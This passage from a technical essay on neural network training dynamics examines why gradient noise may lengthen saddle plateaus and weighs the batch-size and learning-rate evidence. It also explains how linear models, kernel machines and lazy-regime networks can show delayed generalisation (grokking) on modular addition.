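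The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, probably because the network could learn the necessary attention pattern from the frequent names and then use it for the rest. Too much imbalance lengthened the plateau again, and the network learned about rare people more slowly. Training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off.

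### Can gradient noise hold a network on the plateau?

Sahasrabudhe also varied the noise in the gradient. With a batch size of 128 and K = 20, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. At 0.005, the network never left the plateau. Smaller batches, which give noisier gradients, also lengthened it.

| Batch size | Wait in steps | Wait in examples |
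|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes most of the difference in plateau length, measured in steps, to the number of examples in each step. Measured in examples (which Sahasrabudhe calls tokens), the longest plateau was 1.8 times the shortest. Giving 20% of the training examples a wrong candidate as their target lengthened the plateau sixteenfold, but it also makes the task harder.

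Sahasrabudhe found that noise hinders the network's escape from the plateau. If the plateau were a local minimum, noise should instead help the network over the barrier around it. Sahasrabudhe proposes that noise stabilises the marginal prediction by pulling the weights back whenever they start to move away from it.

Noise can have this effect at a saddle. Suppose a small weight is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 at each step, with equal probability. It grows by 5% a step on average, but one step up and one step down together multiply it by 0.9, so after 20 steps it has typically shrunk to about a third of its size. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove for a single weight that SGD can be drawn to a saddle in this way if the noise is strong enough relative to the downward curvature. A shallow saddle needs less noise to hold the weight. In their theory, noise strength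 is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

This works only if the noise disappears at the saddle, as it does for an idle unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Noise that stays the same size there pushes the weights away, which is why random perturbations can speed up an escape. Whether noise slows or speeds up the escape may also depend on how much noise there is. In *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) trained a network with two tanh units on one example at a time and found that it escaped fastest at an intermediate noise level. However, they varied the noise by changing the spread of the inputs, which also changes the task.

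*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which noise also stabilises flat regions of the loss. The model describes how SGD settles in one of several valleys, not how it leaves a saddle.

### Cancelling gradients

Sahasrabudhe attributes the stabilisation to a small gradient at the marginal prediction, where the gradients from a string's K candidates point in different directions and cancel. But the appendix lists gradient cancellation as a falsified explanation of the plateau.

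These statements are compatible. In the colour table, a network at the marginal prediction gives red a probability of 1/4 for Ada. When red is right, the gradient pushes its logit up by 3/4, and in each of the other three cases it pushes the logit down by 1/4, so the average push is zero. This cancellation explains why the network slows down at the marginal prediction. The hypothesis in the appendix predicted that the length of the plateau would grow in proportion to the number of groups, and it did not. The test therefore rejects that formula for the length, but it doesn't rule out cancellation as the reason a plateau exists. Cancellation also can't determine whether a network escapes, because linear and nonlinear networks have the same cancelling gradients at the marginal prediction and only the nonlinear ones escape.

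Cancellation is harder to reconcile with the proposed effect of noise. At the marginal prediction, the average gradient is small, but the gradients from individual examples are large and vanish only once the network answers every example correctly. Over the network as a whole, the plateau is therefore noisier than the solution, so a tendency to drift towards low noise would favour leaving the plateau. The argument works better for the weights that would connect the selector to the output, because their gradients are small on every example while those weights are close to zero, as in the theory of Chen and colleagues.

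### How strong the noise evidence is

The batch-size results give only limited support. The wait, measured in examples, shows no consistent trend between batch sizes of 64 and 512, so the evidence for a delay comes almost entirely from the one run with batches of 32. The run with batches of 512 needed 25% more examples than the one with 256, although its gradients were less noisy. All five waits are multiples of 200 steps, and if Sahasrabudhe checked the loss only that often, rounding could account for nearly all of the 25% difference.

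The results at both ends of the batch-size range have other possible explanations. Beyond a critical batch size, each extra example in a batch adds little, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) says that larger batches hurt performance. With small batches, the running average that AdamW uses to scale its steps covers fewer examples if its decay rate is left unchanged. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that small batches work significantly better when the average covers a fixed number of tokens instead.

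Counting examples may also hide an effect of noise. The batch size doesn't change the average gradient, so without noise all five runs should need about the same number of steps. They ranged from 1,000 to 23,200. AdamW can account for some of this range without any force that pulls the weights back. It divides by the size of the gradients, which noise increases, so the steady part of each step becomes smaller. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 32 makes the noise √16 = 4 times larger, which would make the plateau up to four times longer. The remaining factor of about six could come from noise, or the network may have to be trained on each pair a certain number of times.

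The learning-rate results are harder to dismiss. In a noise-free run with small steps, raising the learning rate by a factor of 6.7 should shorten the wait by the same factor, but here the wait became 3.6 times longer. Runs with three seeds confirm that high learning rates cause long delays. With K = 20, the average wait rose from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. But these runs don't support the claim that the delay always increases with the learning rate. With K = 10, the average fell from 9,867 steps at 0.005 to 8,533 at 0.007, and with K = 5 it was shorter at 0.01 than at 0.005.

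Besides changing the noise, a higher learning rate makes every step larger, which can cause overshooting even with exact gradients. In the usual version of AdamW, it also strengthens the weight decay applied at each step, which shrinks the small weights that have to grow before the network can use the selector.

The two sets of runs are hard to compare. Under the SGD rule of Chen and colleagues, the batch sizes cover a 16-fold range of noise and the learning rates a 6.7-fold range, so batch size should have had the larger effect. For Adam, *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) uses a square-root rule, in which doubling the batch size goes with multiplying the learning rate by √2. Under that rule, the batch sizes correspond to only a fourfold range of learning rates, which makes their smaller effect less surprising.

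Most of the runs used a single seed. Where Sahasrabudhe tried three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22% and 71% of its mean, with a median of 31%. If the standard deviation is 30% of the mean, the longest wait among five independent runs would typically be about twice the shortest, so chance alone could produce a 1.8-fold delay. Runs that share a seed may vary less, since the waits at a fixed number of pairs agreed closely. A 3.6-fold delay is less likely to be chance, particularly as the three-seed runs show the same trend.

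Sahasrabudhe suggests adding noise of equal size in every direction, or averaging the gradients of several small batches before each step. With only 20,000 pairs, it should also be possible to compute the gradient on the whole dataset at every step, which would remove the batch noise. If the plateau still lasted longer at a learning rate of 0.002 than at 0.0003, the cause would have to be something other than gradient noise.

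## What the linear failure shows about sudden generalisation

The linear network's failure to improve on the string task doesn't show that grokking, a sudden rise in performance on unseen examples, needs nonlinear conditional computation. The task doesn't test generalisation, and several linear models do generalise long after fitting their training data.

### A table without a rule

The string q7m2xa has four candidates, one of which is w05d. Suppose the training set leaves out the pair that leads to w05d. No other string shares this target, so w05d never appears in training. If the targets are random, as they were in the 2025 benchmark, the answer could be almost any of the 36⁴ = 1,679,616 strings. The expected loss on the missing pair is then at least about 4 log 36 = 14.3 nats for any network, linear or not.

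The drop from log K to zero is in training loss, and Sahasrabudhe describes no held-out pairs. The closest result to a test of transfer comes from networks that trained on the reverse task first. They then learned the original task 1.31 times as fast at K = 36, but only 0.75 times as fast at K = 5. Both tasks use the same pairs, so this result doesn't measure performance on new pairs either.

The colour table is different because it follows a rule, addition modulo 4. A network that has learned this rule from fifteen cells can fill in the sixteenth. Storing the fifteen cells separately also gives zero training loss, but the network would then get the sixteenth right only by chance.

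### Linear regression can grok

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found grokking in a model with no hidden layer, activation function or gate. The correct answer for each random Gaussian input x is T·x, where T is a fixed "teacher" vector with d entries. A "student" vector S is trained to recover T from N examples by gradient descent on the squared error.

Let D = S − T be the student's error and Σ the matrix that holds the average product of each pair of inputs over the training examples. Under gradient flow with learning rate η₀,

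D(t) = e^(−2η₀Σt) D(0)

The training loss is DᵀΣD and the test loss is DᵀD. With many more examples than input dimensions, Σ is close to the identity matrix and the two losses fall together. With fewer examples, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. An error in such a direction adds little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly, but the error counts in full towards the test loss.

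The ratio λ = d/N determines how slowly the error shrinks in the slowest direction. For λ below 1 and large d, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is about (1 − √λ)². At λ = 0.9 this is 0.0026, so the error in that direction shrinks about 380 times more slowly than in a direction with eigenvalue 1.

Regression has no natural accuracy, so Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors have a normal distribution with variance equal to the loss, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. Accuracy therefore reaches 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. For very small ε, the delay between training and test accuracy is

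Δt = ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η₀(1 − √λ)²)

which grows without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.9 and η₀ = 0.01 it gives about 56,000 steps. At practical thresholds the delay is shorter, as their late-time expressions for the two losses show.

| Threshold ε | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Test accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 130 | step 2,100 |
| 0.001 | step 2,400 | step 22,900 |

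Both rows describe the same training run. Changing the threshold moves the apparent moment of generalisation by more than 20,000 steps, yet nothing unusual happens to the weights or the losses at either moment. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, not a change from memorisation to understanding. They found a similar delay in two-layer networks, both linear and with tanh activations. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, and shows that adding irrelevant inputs to each example lengthens the delay.

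### Delays that don't depend on the threshold

The delay can also appear in the loss, so the threshold isn't the whole explanation. If it were, linear grokking would tell us little about neural networks. Suppose the correct output is x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ quickly learns w₁ ≈ 1. The training loss doesn't depend on w₂, so only weight decay can shrink w₂. On test inputs where x₂ has unit variance, this weight adds w₂² to the loss. If w₂ starts at 1, this contribution takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 0.01 with a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001.

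Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that this happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. A model with more features than training examples always has directions that the examples don't cover. The training error falls at a rate set by the data, while the error in the uncovered directions falls at a rate set by the weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the time this error takes to fall. For 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features and the learning rate and weight decay above, their bounds imply that the training error drops below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. The theorem also covers regression on any fixed nonlinear features of the inputs, if some combination of them gives the right answer.

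In their ICML 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues present their result as the first complete proof of grokking. The earlier paper by Levi and colleagues has a section on weight decay, although Xu and colleagues state that it left weight decay out. Without weight decay, a linear model with λ above 1 never generalises fully, because its test loss can't fall below 1 − 1/λ times its initial value.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found delayed generalisation in classification, measured by ordinary accuracy and without weight decay. They trained logistic regression to separate two classes that differ along one direction and have random noise in d others. This is equivalent to a problem where every example has the same label and the model has a bias b and a vector S of weights on the noise. The right solution uses only b. Test accuracy depends only on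 the ratio |b|/(σ‖S‖), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It is 84% when the ratio is 1 and 97.7% when the ratio is 2.

If d is more than half the number of examples, some choice of S almost certainly classifies every training example correctly from the noise alone. S then keeps growing along with b, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If d is less than half the number of examples, S levels off while b continues to grow, so the model eventually generalises. When d is just below half, S levels off only at a very large size, and b can take arbitrarily long to outgrow it. Beck and colleagues conjecture that other cases of grokking occur near such a critical point.

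These models show that late generalisation doesn't require an interaction, a hidden layer or a saddle, but not that it has to be abrupt. In the example with w₂, the test loss starts falling immediately, completing 10% of its drop by step 530 and 90% by step 11,500. The fall looks sudden mainly on a logarithmic time axis, which papers on grokking commonly use. By contrast, the loss for the squared unit that learned cx dropped in only a small fraction of the time it had spent on the plateau.

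### Why a linear network cannot grok modular addition

A linear model can represent the right answer in all of these examples, but not in modular addition, the task on which researchers first described grokking. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* credits Power and colleagues (2022) with discovering grokking in a shallow transformer.

On the complete table for addition modulo p, the loss of a linear network is at least log p. If a fraction r of the cells is used for training and the network is tested on the rest, it follows that

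r × (training loss) + (1 − r) × (test loss) ≥ log p

A linear network can therefore reduce its training loss below log p only by raising its test loss above log p. With p = 61 and half the cells in the training set, a training loss near zero means a test loss of at least 2 log 61 = 8.22 nats, twice the loss from random guessing.

Ordinary addition gives an extreme example. Number the answers from 0 to p − 1 and give answer c the logit

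2c(a + b) − c²

This is a sum of a term for a and a term for b, so a linear network can produce it. It also equals (a + b)² − (c − a − b)², so the highest logit belongs to the answer closest to a + b. If the training set contains only pairs with a + b below p, which make up just over half the table, the network classifies all of them correctly, and scaling up the logits brings its training loss towards zero. On every other pair it outputs p − 1, which is wrong. Its accuracy on the whole table is still 51% for p = 61, so an experiment should measure test loss as well as accuracy.

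On this task, then, the limit on linear networks does extend to generalisation. A model must be nonlinear in its inputs to reduce its loss on unseen sums below log p while also fitting its training set. Only this part of Sahasrabudhe's inference holds, and it follows from the algebra of the task, not from the linear training run.

### Fitting an interaction without generalising

Being able to represent an interaction isn't enough for a model to generalise. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole et al., 2024) describes training recursive feature machines on arithmetic modulo 61. These models are built from a kernel machine, which predicts the output for a new input by adding up contributions from the training examples, weighted by a measure of similarity called a kernel. They are not neural networks and don't use gradient descent.

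Each iteration of the algorithm fits the kernel machine exactly to the training examples, measures which directions in the input most affect the output, and gives those directions more weight in the kernel. The training loss is zero at every iteration. The test loss and accuracy barely changed for about eight iterations, and then accuracy quickly rose to 100%.

The early iterations fail because of the starting kernel. Each input has one indicator for a and one for b, and the quadratic kernel gives two pairs a similarity of 4 if both numbers match, 1 if one matches and 0 if neither does. An unseen pair never matches a training pair in both numbers, so its prediction is the sum of a term from training pairs that share a and a term from those that share b. This makes the prediction additive, like the logits of a linear network. The kernel machine can fit the training table because every training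 pair matches itself, but on new pairs it is no better than an additive model.

Test accuracy may even fall below chance. Each answer occurs once in every row and column of the table, so the right answer for an unseen pair (a, b) never occurs in training with a or with b. The other answers often do, and they tend to score higher. This argument follows from the form of the kernel and doesn't appear in the paper, but it fits the near-zero test accuracy that Mallinar and colleagues report.

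The features that the machine eventually learned include a p-by-p block that compares the first number of one pair with the second number of another. The block is circulant, meaning that each entry depends only on the difference between the two numbers modulo p. This structure helps because (a, b) and (a′, b′) have the same sum exactly when b′ − a = b − a′. For example, 10 + 20 and 13 + 17 are equal, and both differences are 7. The kernel adds the two corresponding entries and squares the result. If the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, the square averages 4/3 when the two differences are equal and 7/6 when they aren't. Pairs with the same sum therefore tend to be more similar, even if they have no number in common.

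Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on them. It generalised without learning any features and outperformed the recursive feature machine. The transformation is linear, so it wouldn't help a linear network. The kernel supplies the interaction, and the circulant matrix makes that interaction useful for unseen pairs.

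Neural networks seem to find a similar solution. Two-layer networks with quadratic activations also developed circulant features while their test accuracy was still close to zero. Networks given such features from the start and trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given ordinary indicators had not reached it after 3,000.

Mallinar and colleagues connect these features to an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues (2023), among others, identified in trained networks. The algorithm treats each number as an angle and gives answer c a score built from terms such as

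cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for different whole numbers k. Every term has its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. In the colour table, with k = 1, the right colour scores 1 and the others score 0, −1 and 0. Computing cos(a + b) requires the products cos a · cos b and sin a · sin b, which are interactions. Unlike an indicator for each pair, these products have the same meaning in every cell of the table.

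### From fixed features to learned ones

A neural network that starts with unhelpful features can fit its training data before it changes them. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), this is the proposed cause of grokking. When the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, a network behaves approximately like

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

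where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. This model is linear in the weights but can be nonlinear in the inputs, so it amounts to regression on fixed features. Researchers call training in this regime lazy, and they call it rich once the features change.

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict the square of one linear combination of D inputs. To generalise on this task, a network needs on the order of D² examples if its features are fixed, but only D if it learns them. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. If the training set size is between these numbers, a lazy network can fit the training set without generalising, then improve on new examples once its features change.

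Multiplying the network's output by a constant α controlled the delay. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the training examples, so the features hardly change at first. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and reducing it made the delay disappear. Setting α to 0.15 also removed grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In both the quadratic task and a version of modular addition, training used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the overall size of the weights grew. Grokking therefore doesn't require the weights to shrink.

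Large initial weights have the same effect as a large α, so varying the initial weights can help tell this delay apart from a saddle plateau. Smaller initial weights should shorten the delay if the network generalises late because its features change slowly, but lengthen it if the network is stuck at a saddle. Sahasrabudhe doesn't report varying the initial weights on the string task, where doing so could show whether smaller weights lengthen the plateau, as they should at a saddle.

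Xu and colleagues point out that no one has rigorously proved that the change from lazy to rich training causes grokking, although many experiments support it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) adds that the causal role of weight size is still unclear. The linear models above grok while their features stay fixed, so a change of features can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues also cite an argument by Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) that grokking may appear only in very specific situations and so have limited practical relevance.

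### Two kinds of linearity and the shape of the curve

We can sort the models by whether their output is linear in the inputs and whether it is linear in the weights.

| | Linear in the weights | Nonlinear in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the inputs | Linear and logistic regression. Interaction: no. Saddle plateaus from small initial weights: no. | Deep linear networks. Interaction: no. Saddle plateaus: yes, if the target has a linear part. |
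| Nonlinear in the inputs | Regression on fixed product features. Interaction: yes, if the features include it. Saddle plateaus: no. | ReLU networks and transformers. Interaction: yes. Saddle plateaus: yes. |

When the target contains an interaction, nonlinearity in the inputs determines how far the loss can fall, but not when or how quickly it falls. For example, regression on the right product features can learn modular addition without stalling at a saddle, because its loss is convex in the weights.

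Nonlinearity in the weights can explain why the loss plateaus near a saddle and then drops sharply. A deep linear network with enough data can therefore generalise suddenly on a linear target. Its training and test losses fall together, so this sudden generalisation is not grokking.

A gap between fitting and generalising requires a training set that leaves part of the solution undetermined or only weakly determined. Weight decay, slow directions in the data or a change of features can later close the gap. All four kinds of model can have such a gap, but the linear ones can close it only if the target is linear. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* compares its predicted plateaus with the training loss of a transformer that groks modular arithmetic, but the resemblance is only qualitative and doesn't show that a saddle causes the delay in generalising to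 unseen examples.

### One task for all four models

An experimenter could separate these effects by training all four kinds of model on one task that has both a linear part and an interaction. Suppose there are 122 names, in two families of 61, and 61 values of the selector z. Each family has its own 61 possible answers, and within a family the right answer is the name's number plus z, modulo 61. The experimenter trains on a random half of the 7,442 pairs of name and z and tests on the rest.

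A model that has learned nothing has a loss of log 122 = 4.80 nats. It can lower the loss to log 61 = 4.11 by learning which family each name belongs to, which requires no interaction between the name and z. Only a model that combines the name with z can go lower on the held-out pairs while also fitting the training pairs. The table gives the expected results for small initial weights.

| Model | Learning the family: 4.80 to 4.11 nats | Learning the sum: 4.11 nats to near 0 on held-out pairs |
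|---|---|---|
| logistic regression on names and z | gradual | never |
| deep linear network | plateau, then a sharp drop | never |
| logistic regression on products of sines and cosines | gradual | gradual |
| the same deep network with ReLUs | plateau, then a sharp drop | plateau, then a sharp drop |

The two models without an interaction may not stay at exactly 4.11, because fitting chance patterns in the training half can raise their test loss. The regression on sines and cosines also needs the name indicators to tell the families apart.

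The ReLU entry for the sum is the least certain. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with quadratic activations that generalised from half of the pairs modulo 61, but they used AdamW. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but with 90% of the pairs and a modulus of 23. The experimenter might therefore need more training pairs, quadratic activations or some weight decay. Repeating the runs with larger initial weights would show whether any delay on the held-out pairs comes from a saddle or from features that change too slowly.

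A second version of the task would replace the sums in each family with a random table in which every answer still occurs once for each name and once for each z. The same limit applies to linear networks on the complete table, but no addition rule links the cells. If the ReLU network took equally long to leave its training plateau in both versions, the rule would have little to do with the escape. Its held-out loss on the original task would show whether it had learned the sums or only stored the pairs.
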